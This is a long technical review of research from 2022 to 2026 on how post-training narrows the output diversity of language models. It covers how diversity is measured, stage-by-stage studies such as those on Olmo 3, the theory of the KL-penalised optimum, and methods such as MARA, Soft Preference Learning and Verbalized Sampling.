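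The author also tried the story about LaMDA's lawyer on davinci. Somebody soon left in six of the ten continuations, and three other continuations fell into loops. The lawyer's departure may therefore be due more to the prompt than to post-training. But the author used a temperature of 0.3, which turns a 60–40 choice into about 79–21 and makes any model's outputs more alike. The test shows that a base model can produce the same ending, but not how often it would at temperature 1.

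Commenters objected to the choice of base model. The first version of the post used davinci, but neither of the newer models had started from it. On one prompt, davinci had the lowest entropy of the models. After the author switched to code-davinci-002, the base model no longer clearly had the lowest entropy on any prompt, though the other results changed little. A commenter reported that OpenAI was withdrawing access to code-davinci-002, which would make the comparison hard for outsiders to repeat.

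The post suggested that the KL penalty explains the difference between the two methods, because it limits how much the entropy can fall in RLHF, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The author warned that this mathematical limit might be too loose to matter in practice. In the discussion, the author also cited an Anthropic paper which suggested that the penalty might be irrelevant, and used it to argue that RLHF needs no special protection against collapse. But if the penalty is irrelevant, it can't be what preserved variety in text-davinci-003.

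### Many wordings, one ending

The essayist Gwern disagreed with the reply, based on several hours he had spent generating waka, a form of Japanese verse. He found none of the poems from text-davinci-003 usable because they all sounded like greeting cards. With text-davinci-002, he could easily vary the topic and even the form. He ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 as the least. This is one reader's impression, with no blind comparison, but it covers whole poems, which the test with random numbers didn't.

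He suggested that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. In the wedding case, each token might have many plausible alternatives, and the stories could take different routes, but they would all arrive at a wedding. The token probabilities could then look normal even though every reader would notice the repetition.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a model writes 500-token stories with an average entropy of 3 nats per token, or 1,500 nats per story. The stories have 20 equally likely kinds of ending, and the rest of the text is equally varied for each kind. If training then makes every story end in a wedding, the total entropy falls by log 20, or 3.0 nats. This is only 0.2% of the total, or 0.006 nats per token, which noise in a small test can easily hide.

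The same example shows a limit of the KL penalty. If the new model writes wedding stories exactly as the old one did, its KL divergence from the old model is also log 20, or 3.0 nats for the whole story. A model trained with the penalty could therefore lose 19 of the 20 endings and still be close to the old model by this measure.

Gwern proposed comparing longer texts or their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The reply's author had already tried OpenAI's embeddings and given up, because similar answers seemed to have embeddings that were far apart. The author also said the post wasn't meant to show that janus's results were wrong. Both sides could be right about their own examples, since a model can choose numbers more evenly than its predecessor and still write a narrower range of poems. Later studies tested whole texts from models whose training the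 researchers controlled.

### Calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, from March 2023, contained a chart that both sides discussed. It plots the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions against the probabilities it assigned to its answers, before and after post-training. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are correct 70% of the time. The base model was almost perfectly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration clearly worse.

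Gwern took this as confirmation that reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour drastically. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* added a note accepting it as a case in which RLHF lowers entropy, but still found no strong reason to expect more collapse from RLHF than from fine-tuning. The chart can't settle whether RLHF causes more collapse, because it shows the model only before and after post-training as a whole.

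It is also indirect evidence about variety. Suppose that on four-option questions a base model gives its preferred option a probability of 70% and each of the others 10%, and the preferred option is right 70% of the time. If training raises the preferred option to 95% and splits the rest evenly, the entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.25 nats, and the model becomes overconfident. But its first choice is the same, and each question has only one right answer. The user loses a reliable signal of uncertainty, which is a different problem from getting the same poem every time.

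### How janus saw the post later

In a later review of the post, janus wrote that its biggest contribution was "popularizing having a phrase" for mode collapse in language models, and that it was otherwise a case study whose exact details didn't matter much. After rereading the post, janus added that it had introduced more useful and general concepts than janus had first given it credit for. janus also valued the post as an example of a then-rare kind of research, in which people study a model's open-ended behaviour before deciding which questions to ask.

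## 2023 to 2026: measuring how much post-training narrows output

The first evidence about aligned language models came from a few prompts and from models whose training OpenAI had not fully described. From 2023, researchers compared models whose training they controlled or whose developers had published every stage, and they automatically scored the variety of thousands of answers. Most found that post-training makes repeated answers to a prompt more alike, but researchers disagreed about which stage is responsible and how much of the lost variety matters.

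### Scoring a set of texts

Most of these studies draw several answers to one prompt and score the whole set. The simplest scores count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Dividing the number of different n-grams by the total penalises long answers, because common words recur. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides instead by the number of different n-grams expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

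EAD = U / (V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T))

Here U is the number of different n-grams and T is the total. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 draws, the expected number of different n-grams is about 4,877, so the correction changes the result by less than 3%. A greater weakness is that rewording one idea raises the score. For example, "Time is a river" and "The hours flow like a stream" share no word pairs.

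Embedding distance is meant to compare meaning instead. A network turns each answer into an embedding, and the score is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. The score is 0 when all the embeddings are the same and about 1 when the answers are unrelated.

The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of answers. The program divides the table of similarities by the number of answers, finds its eigenvalues λ and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ). For 16 answers, the score runs from 1 (all identical) to 16 (all unrelated). The table shows three sets of 16 answers:

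| Set of 16 answers | Embedding distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 identical, one unrelated | 0.125 | 1.26 |
| All different, every pair with similarity 0.875 | 0.125 | 1.97 |
| Two unrelated groups of eight identical answers | 0.53 | 2.00 |

The average distance is the same in the first two rows, although one set contains a real alternative and the other contains 16 variations of one idea. The Vendi Score is nearly the same in the last two rows, so a set with a score of 2 may contain two distinct ideas, but doesn't necessarily.

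Another measure uses a network trained for natural language inference (NLI), which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The measure is 0 when all the answers imply one another, 1 when they are logically unrelated and more than 1 when contradictions outweigh agreement. It can detect opposite conclusions in similar wording, which embeddings may place close together. But the usual version compares sentences in the same position in each answer, so it can misjudge answers that make the same points in a different order.

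### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reported the first controlled comparison of SFT with RLHF. It also included best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the language model on those scores.

They measured variety among repeated answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. In summarisation, RLHF reduced both kinds, according to several measures of wording and meaning. Summaries of different posts therefore became more alike, though far less so than in Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised model.

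However, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the same study found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following. RLHF therefore doesn't narrow output equally on every task. To show that the method alone causes the loss of diversity, an experiment would also have to vary the training data separately from the method.

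Later studies attributed the loss of variety to different stages of post-training. One attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT, another attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, and a third found the steepest drop in story writing at DPO. The choice of measure can also affect the answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. Gwern had made a similar distinction in 2023 when he objected to tests based on next-token entropy.

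### Olmo 3, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of output diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and the model from each stage. They compared three lines of post-training that started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

The Think line is trained to reason at length before it answers, while the Instruct line is trained to answer directly. Both go through SFT, followed by DPO and RLVR. SFT for the Think line used about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, and SFT for the Instruct line used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards.

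Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from school maths to fiction. For the Think models, they removed the reasoning and scored only the final answer. The table gives the change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's distance:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
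| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The average distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Both measurements used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. The developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, so its distribution is probably wider than the comparison suggests.

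Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop in the Think line to its two teachers, whose answers cover a narrow range. This is plausible, but comparing the Think and Instruct lines does not isolate the teachers' effect. Instruct's SFT began from the Think model that had already lost 62%, so training on more varied examples recovered 24 points. The two lines also differ in answer format and preference data. A decisive test would train two copies of the same base model on equal amounts of data, one from two teachers and the other from many, and leave everything else unchanged.

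The RL-Zero result is also weaker evidence than it looks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the RL-Zero models answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Reinforcement learning may have preserved variety in the RL-Zero models partly because it changed them so little. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety on the same problems. A fair test of reinforcement learning would compare models at the same accuracy.

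### More varied words, more similar meanings

On open-ended tasks, the post-trained models used more varied wording, but their answers became more similar in meaning. In story writing, the Think line's EAD, which measures variety in wording, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance, which measures difference in meaning, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that aligned models express the same content in varied words.

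Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each answer, which the score counts along with repetition between answers. Base models tend to fall into loops, particularly when the prompt doesn't indicate where to stop, and post-training could raise EAD just by reducing this looping. On GSM8K, however, the Think line's EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the Think line lost 78% of its embedding distance, but its NLI score stayed above 1. Its answers had therefore become similar in other ways but still contradicted one another. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence. Human readers could settle this by sorting the answers by position.

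They also tested whether the reasoning format itself narrows the answers, by making the Think models skip their reasoning. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their summarisation results don't fit this. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on one set of news articles. Summary quality on those articles fell by 48%, so much of the added variety may consist of bad summaries.

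### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

When a model stops making mistakes, its output also becomes less varied. If half of a base model's answers are correct and identical, and the other half contain many different errors, training that removes every error also removes all the variety, but no correct answers are lost. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this kind of quality control accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity after alignment.

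Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks that a program can mark. They calculated the fall in embedding distance among all answers, then checked how much of it remained among correct answers alone:

| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Maths | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

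Quality control explains nearly all of the measured loss of diversity on one programming test but little of it on format instructions. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had a Vendi Score of about 1.7, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the post-trained models on most of the tasks. The base model got about 8.5 of its 16 answers right, while the post-trained models got about 15. The Vendi Score tends to rise with the number of answers, so the real gap is probably somewhat larger.

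In the programming results, the narrowing among correct solutions appears greater when programs are compared by structure than by text embeddings. However, the two values that Karouzos and colleagues compare, 0.53 for Think and 0.89 for the base and RL-Zero models, come from different benchmarks.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measured variety only among outputs of high enough quality, and found more of it in preference-tuned models. This finding and the Olmo results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a base model writes four good stories out of 16, all with different plots, and a tuned model writes 16 good stories with six plots between them. The tuned model produces more distinct plots among its good stories, but any two of those stories are more likely to share a plot.

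The comparison that matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who samples 16 drafts and discards the bad ones is better off with the tuned model. A publisher who collects one good story from each of a thousand users might find the base model's spread more valuable. To settle whether preference tuning reduces variety, a study would need to report both the number of distinct good outputs in a fixed number of attempts and the number of distinct outputs among a fixed number of good ones. For fiction, people would also have to judge quality, whereas the Olmo study used a language model as the judge. It rated the post-trained models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though their Vendi Score had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6.

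### Reasoning models and repeated attempts

Variety is also useful when a program can check many attempts and keep one that works. Researchers measure success in this setting with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when k is large. If so, RLVR may mostly make a model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find, while making rarer solutions even less likely.

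An invented example with two problems shows how the ranking can reverse. The second and third columns give the chance of a correct answer on one attempt:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 78% |
| After RLVR | 95% | 1% | 48% | 57% |

The trained model does better with one attempt but worse with 16, because training made it less likely to solve problem B. It can still solve B, and with 500 attempts it would do so with a probability of 99%. A lower pass@k at one value of k therefore doesn't show that training removed an ability.

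Guessing also raises scores at high values of k. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A decisive comparison would use hard problems, give both models enough attempts for their scores to level off, and check the reasoning behind each correct answer.

The Olmo results only partly match those of Yue and colleagues. On GSM8K, every model, including the base model, scored 94% to 97% with 16 attempts. Among the post-trained models, Think scored higher than Instruct on HumanEval with one attempt (87.7% to 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% to 98.2%). This is the pattern expected of a narrower model, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap at 16 attempts is about four problems.

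Majority voting, which takes the most common of several final answers, gave clearer results. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both got about 49% right on single attempts. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model and seven for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues link the larger gain to the RL-Zero model's correct answers, which were twice as varied as the Think model's. But correct answers to an algebra problem all count as the same vote, however different the methods. Only variety among the wrong answers helps directly, because scattered errors are less likely to outvote the right answer.

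### Similarity between different companies' models

The studies above compare a model with its own earlier versions. *Artificial Hivemind* also compared models from different developers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, and the paper reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model labelled what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The paper also reanalysed 2,150 answers from the original study, written by 43 openly available models, and found that 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving.

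These counts contradict the description of two clusters, but they show at least as much sameness, since models from three competing companies used the same metaphor in four out of five answers. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this concentration, but they object that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example overstates how alike the models are in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the paper's similarity threshold. *Artificial Hivemind* treated pairs of answers with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as convergent and compared them with answers to unrelated prompts, whose median similarity was about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs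 exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than the topic and format would explain, but by less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

Neither study asked people for metaphors. Many people might also compare time to a river, since the idea is very old. To establish that the models are unusually alike, researchers would need to give the same prompts to a large group of people and sort their answers by idea in the same way. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which measures how varied a model's answers are, uses human variety as its standard. Researchers often cite it as evidence that post-training makes responses less diverse.

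Lake, Choi and Durrett offer another explanation, that an aligned model may combine several views in one answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues' data also illustrate this. In 132 of the 750 answers, the model gave a list of metaphors instead of choosing one. Five of the 15 models wrote most of these lists, and 26 of the 37 comparisons in the data appeared only in these lists. A model that gave the same list every time would have an embedding distance of zero between its answers, although each reader would see several ideas.

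Pooling is a good reason to distrust such scores for questions with several defensible answers, much like Christiano's example of a model that always answers "Probably". But it can't explain why outputs are similar when the model has to choose one option, such as a character's name. To show that pooling accounts for most of the loss, a study would need to list the distinct points in many base-model answers and check how many appear in a single answer from the aligned model.

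### Measuring against a human target

Most of these studies treat the base model as the reference, although nobody requires an assistant to be as varied as its base model. Skobelev and colleagues instead compared models with groups of people. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(x)²

The ratio R = C(model)/C(people) uses the same idea as Arora and Zhang's birthday test for GANs. C is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match. R is 1 when the model is as varied as the people, above 1 when it is too narrow and below 1 when it is too varied. If people split evenly between two options, their collision probability is 0.5. A model that splits 90 to 10 has a collision probability of 0.82, which gives R = 1.64.

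Skobelev and colleagues asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models gave answers that were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, where 1 matches the human level and higher ratios mean narrower answers. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began near 1. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on real responses. This at first made Qwen3.5-2B's answers narrower, with a ratio of up to 2.22, but beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

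A ratio of 1 shows only that the amount of variety is right, and a model could still split its answers in the right proportions between the wrong options. Here the answers themselves also improved, since the median total variation distance between models and people fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11.

Some models produced output that was more varied than their target. Small networks trained from scratch on a made-up language did this when they had seen very little data. Before Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned them, the two Qwen models also wrote more varied programs than people did in a test on programming problems, and the lowest median ratio was 0.74. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratios of all four models closer to 1, whether they had started above or below it.

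The Olmo study helps to explain a weakness in the programming result. The human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may consist of errors. Comparing only correct programs would show whether the models solved the problems in more ways than people did.

Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence, √KL(p||q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the gap to 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on enough varied human data should therefore not leave a model's output much narrower than human writing, if the model learns the distribution well. This limit is of little use for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, the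 divergence reaches 1 nat after 100 tokens. The limit is then 1, which is already the largest possible gap between two probabilities.

These experiments trained models to imitate survey respondents or programmers, not to act as assistants. They show that fine-tuning can preserve variety when the data contain it, but they did not include preference training. To show that ordinary post-training need not narrow a model's output, researchers would have to run every stage of it, including preference training, on varied human data and compare the model's open-ended answers with those of a matched group of people.

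### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model that always suggests the same metaphor might still write a different one if asked to. *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that more general solutions would have to come from training, because min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, had helped little. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method doesn't rule out others, and showed that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. Karouzos and colleagues also concluded that changes during use can't solve the problem alone, but they tested only removing the reasoning, not prompts that ask for variety.

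*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates two kinds of loss. In default collapse, a model rarely expresses some perspectives unless the user asks for them. In steerability loss, it also becomes worse at expressing them on request. For example, an assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default can still be useful to a vegan if it changes its suggestions when the user mentions their diet.

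To see whether training causes both, Dierking and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models towards one side, and at intervals tested them in three ways:

1. They asked the question with no instruction about values, to measure the default.
2. They told the model to answer according to one side and then the other, to measure steerability.
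3. They described one side's values and asked which answer matched them, to measure whether the model could recognise that side.

With SFT, the models chose the trained side on almost every new question within a small fraction of the first epoch, but they lost steerability more slowly. RLHF and DPO produced both effects too, and weaker KL regularisation worsened the loss of steerability. The effects also spread to topics the training questions had not covered. Steerability declined later when models answered in their own words than on multiple-choice questions, so for a while some could still argue for a side whose answer they no longer selected.

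Most steering failures came with a recognition failure, so refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of them. At the end of training, the Llama 3.1 models could barely recognise or follow the opposing side. A short round of training on recognition questions raised both abilities above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the abilities hard to access rather than erasing them. But the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the improvement may have carried over from one to the other.

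Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided data, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many goals and values. Their results therefore show that strong training in one direction can damage steerability, but not how much steerability a typical assistant has lost. Running the same three tests on published models from every stage of ordinary post-training, such as those of Olmo 3, would show how much a clear request can reverse the narrowing in real models.

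## 2022 to 2026: explanations of the narrowing, and methods built on them

If training only maximizes a language model's average reward, the best result is to put all the probability on the top-scoring answer. The average reward is Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the probability of answer y and r(y) is its score. A model that gives two answers equally often, with scores of 0.90 and 0.89, averages 0.895, so training can still raise the average by 0.005 by eliminating the second answer. Similarly, a GAN's generator facing a fixed discriminator does best by producing only the output that the discriminator scores highest.

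In a GAN, the discriminator can learn to reject repeated images, which may make the generator cycle from one kind of image to another. A reward model usually stays fixed during training and doesn't penalise repetition, so training can settle on a single answer.

Developers usually train with a KL penalty as well as a reward. Researchers disagree about why output narrows despite the penalty. Some attribute it to the objective, and others to the human raters, the way training updates the model, or the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning.

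### The best model under a KL penalty

With the penalty, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z, and substituting that into J gives

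J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π||π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore π*.

Korbak and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this is a form of Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. When β is small, the reward counts as very strong evidence.

For any two answers, the formula gives

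π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. If their rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the split stays at 60/40 whatever the value of β. If B's reward is higher by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and B gets 99% of the probability.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that π* gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can give, and uses this result to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But if β is 0.01 in the example above, A's probability is about 3 × 10⁻²², which is too small for A to appear in any practical number of samples.

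### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that diversity collapse is a natural consequence of correct optimisation. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally probable. A model that gives only the higher-reward answer has therefore learned exactly what the objective specifies.

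Equal rewards, which are usual in RLVR, cause a different problem because they don't correct the reference model's imbalance. If the reference model gives 99 standard proofs for every unusual one, so does the best trained model, whatever the value of β.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In the 60/40 example, if B's reward is 0.5 higher, the two answers are equally likely at β = 0.5/log 1.5, or about 1.23. A stronger penalty than this makes A more likely, and a weaker one B.

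GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than its strength. If the penalty uses forward KL, KL(π_ref||π), the best model is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratio unchanged. With a lead of 0.5 for B, the formulas give A these shares:

| β | A's share, reverse KL | A's share, forward KL |
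|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰% | 1.2% |

A weaker penalty favours B in both columns, which supports their point about strength. But when the penalty is weak, the direction of the KL also matters a great deal. As β falls, the lower-scoring answer's share shrinks exponentially under reverse KL but only roughly in proportion to β under forward KL. This fits *The Choice of Divergence* (2026), which attributes the loss of pass@k in RLVR partly to the standard use of reverse KL and criticises researchers for largely overlooking the alternatives.

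GX-Chen and colleagues responded to their diagnosis by changing the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works as follows:

1. The program samples a batch of answers and scores them.
2. Among the answers whose reward reaches a threshold, it picks the one most probable under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. It replaces the reward of every answer y above the threshold with r(z) + β log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].
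4. Training continues as usual with the new rewards.

Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), so every answer above the threshold gets the same probability. In the 60/40 example with equal rewards of 1 and β = 0.1, MARA raises B's reward to 1.04, which makes the best split 50/50.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under ordinary training with several penalty strengths, all but one of the runs ended with the model producing only one of the numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

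The results were less clear for open-ended questions. The table compares MARA with RLOO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, on a small chat model. "Distinct kinds" is the average number of functionally different answers per question, with a standard error of about 0.25. The reward comes from a reward model not used in training.

| Model | Reward | Distinct kinds | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
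| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the reward, and the forward version probably produced more kinds of answer than RLOO did. Neither version restored the embedding distance lost in training, possibly because MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts rather than those of the ideas readers notice. If one joke has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, MARA's target gives the first joke 100 times as much probability.

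### Raters who disagree, and raters who like familiar text

In RLHF, the size of a reward lead comes from human choices. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the share p of raters who prefer y to y′ depends on the difference between the two rewards:

r(y) − r(y′) = log[p/(1 − p)]

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combined this rule with the formula for π*. If the reference model finds two answers equally likely, the trained model's best ratio between them is

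[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer y, the odds are 4 to 1, and β = 0.1 raises them to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. At the same β, a response preferred by 55% of raters makes up 88% of the output.

This is harmful when the split reflects a real difference in values or taste. A model trained on the views of a divided population would give the majority's view almost every time. It would also choose one of two synonyms almost every time, even if raters only slightly preferred it.

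Slocum and colleagues attribute the problem to the KL penalty, though without any penalty the narrowing would be worse. Their more precise complaint is that one coefficient controls both parts of the penalty, the entropy bonus and the pull towards the reference model. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives these parts separate coefficients, α and β. The best model then becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) e^(r(y)/α)

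At α = 1, an 80/20 split among raters gives an 80/20 split in the output if the reference model assigns the answers equal probability. Setting α equal to β restores the ordinary penalty.

The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole texts. Unlike ordinary temperature, which acts on one token at a time, it never changes which texts are most probable. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO, and it kept naming the doctor in its stories "Dr. Amelia". Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 varied the stories but filled some of them with non-words. Soft Preference Learning at α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text.

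However, they did not recommend full proportional representation. Quality fell at high values of α, and the best results came from settings between the ordinary penalty and α = 1. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the training data, and much of this disagreement may have been random error, which amplifying the majority preference would reduce.

Raters can also narrow output by agreeing too much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that people prefer text that feels familiar, even when it is no better. They called this typicality bias and modelled it by adding a term to the reward:

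r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias (a different quantity from the α in Soft Preference Learning), and the reference model's probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, the bias therefore acts like a lower temperature. The most likely answers become even more likely, and the ranking stays the same. For example, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 94/6.

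To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted value of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

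This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but it doesn't prove that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may give the clearer one a higher probability. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, a per-token weight of 0.57 corresponds to a whole-answer weight of 0.0057, which makes γ only 1.06 at β = 0.1. That could still matter between long answers, whose log-probabilities can differ by dozens of nats, but it would hardly change a 60/40 split.

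### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response to each prompt, but that the typical response to a request for a distribution is varied. As evidence, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states. The probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

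In creative writing, the method gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time, measured by embedding distance. Human judges also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

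For jokes, most of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities added more for poems and stories. They also let the user adjust the variety, for instance by asking only for answers with a probability below 10%.

The method was also useful for making training data. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 maths problems and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with lists and 36.1% with Verbalized Sampling.

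Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared Verbalized Sampling with a simpler prompt that asks for as many different answers as possible. Their score adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides the total by the best possible total. The table shows the results for 100 answers to each of a set of open-ended questions:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
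|---|---|---|
| All possible answers | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| All possible answers, with probabilities | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Original Verbalized Sampling prompt | 15.3% | 11.1% |

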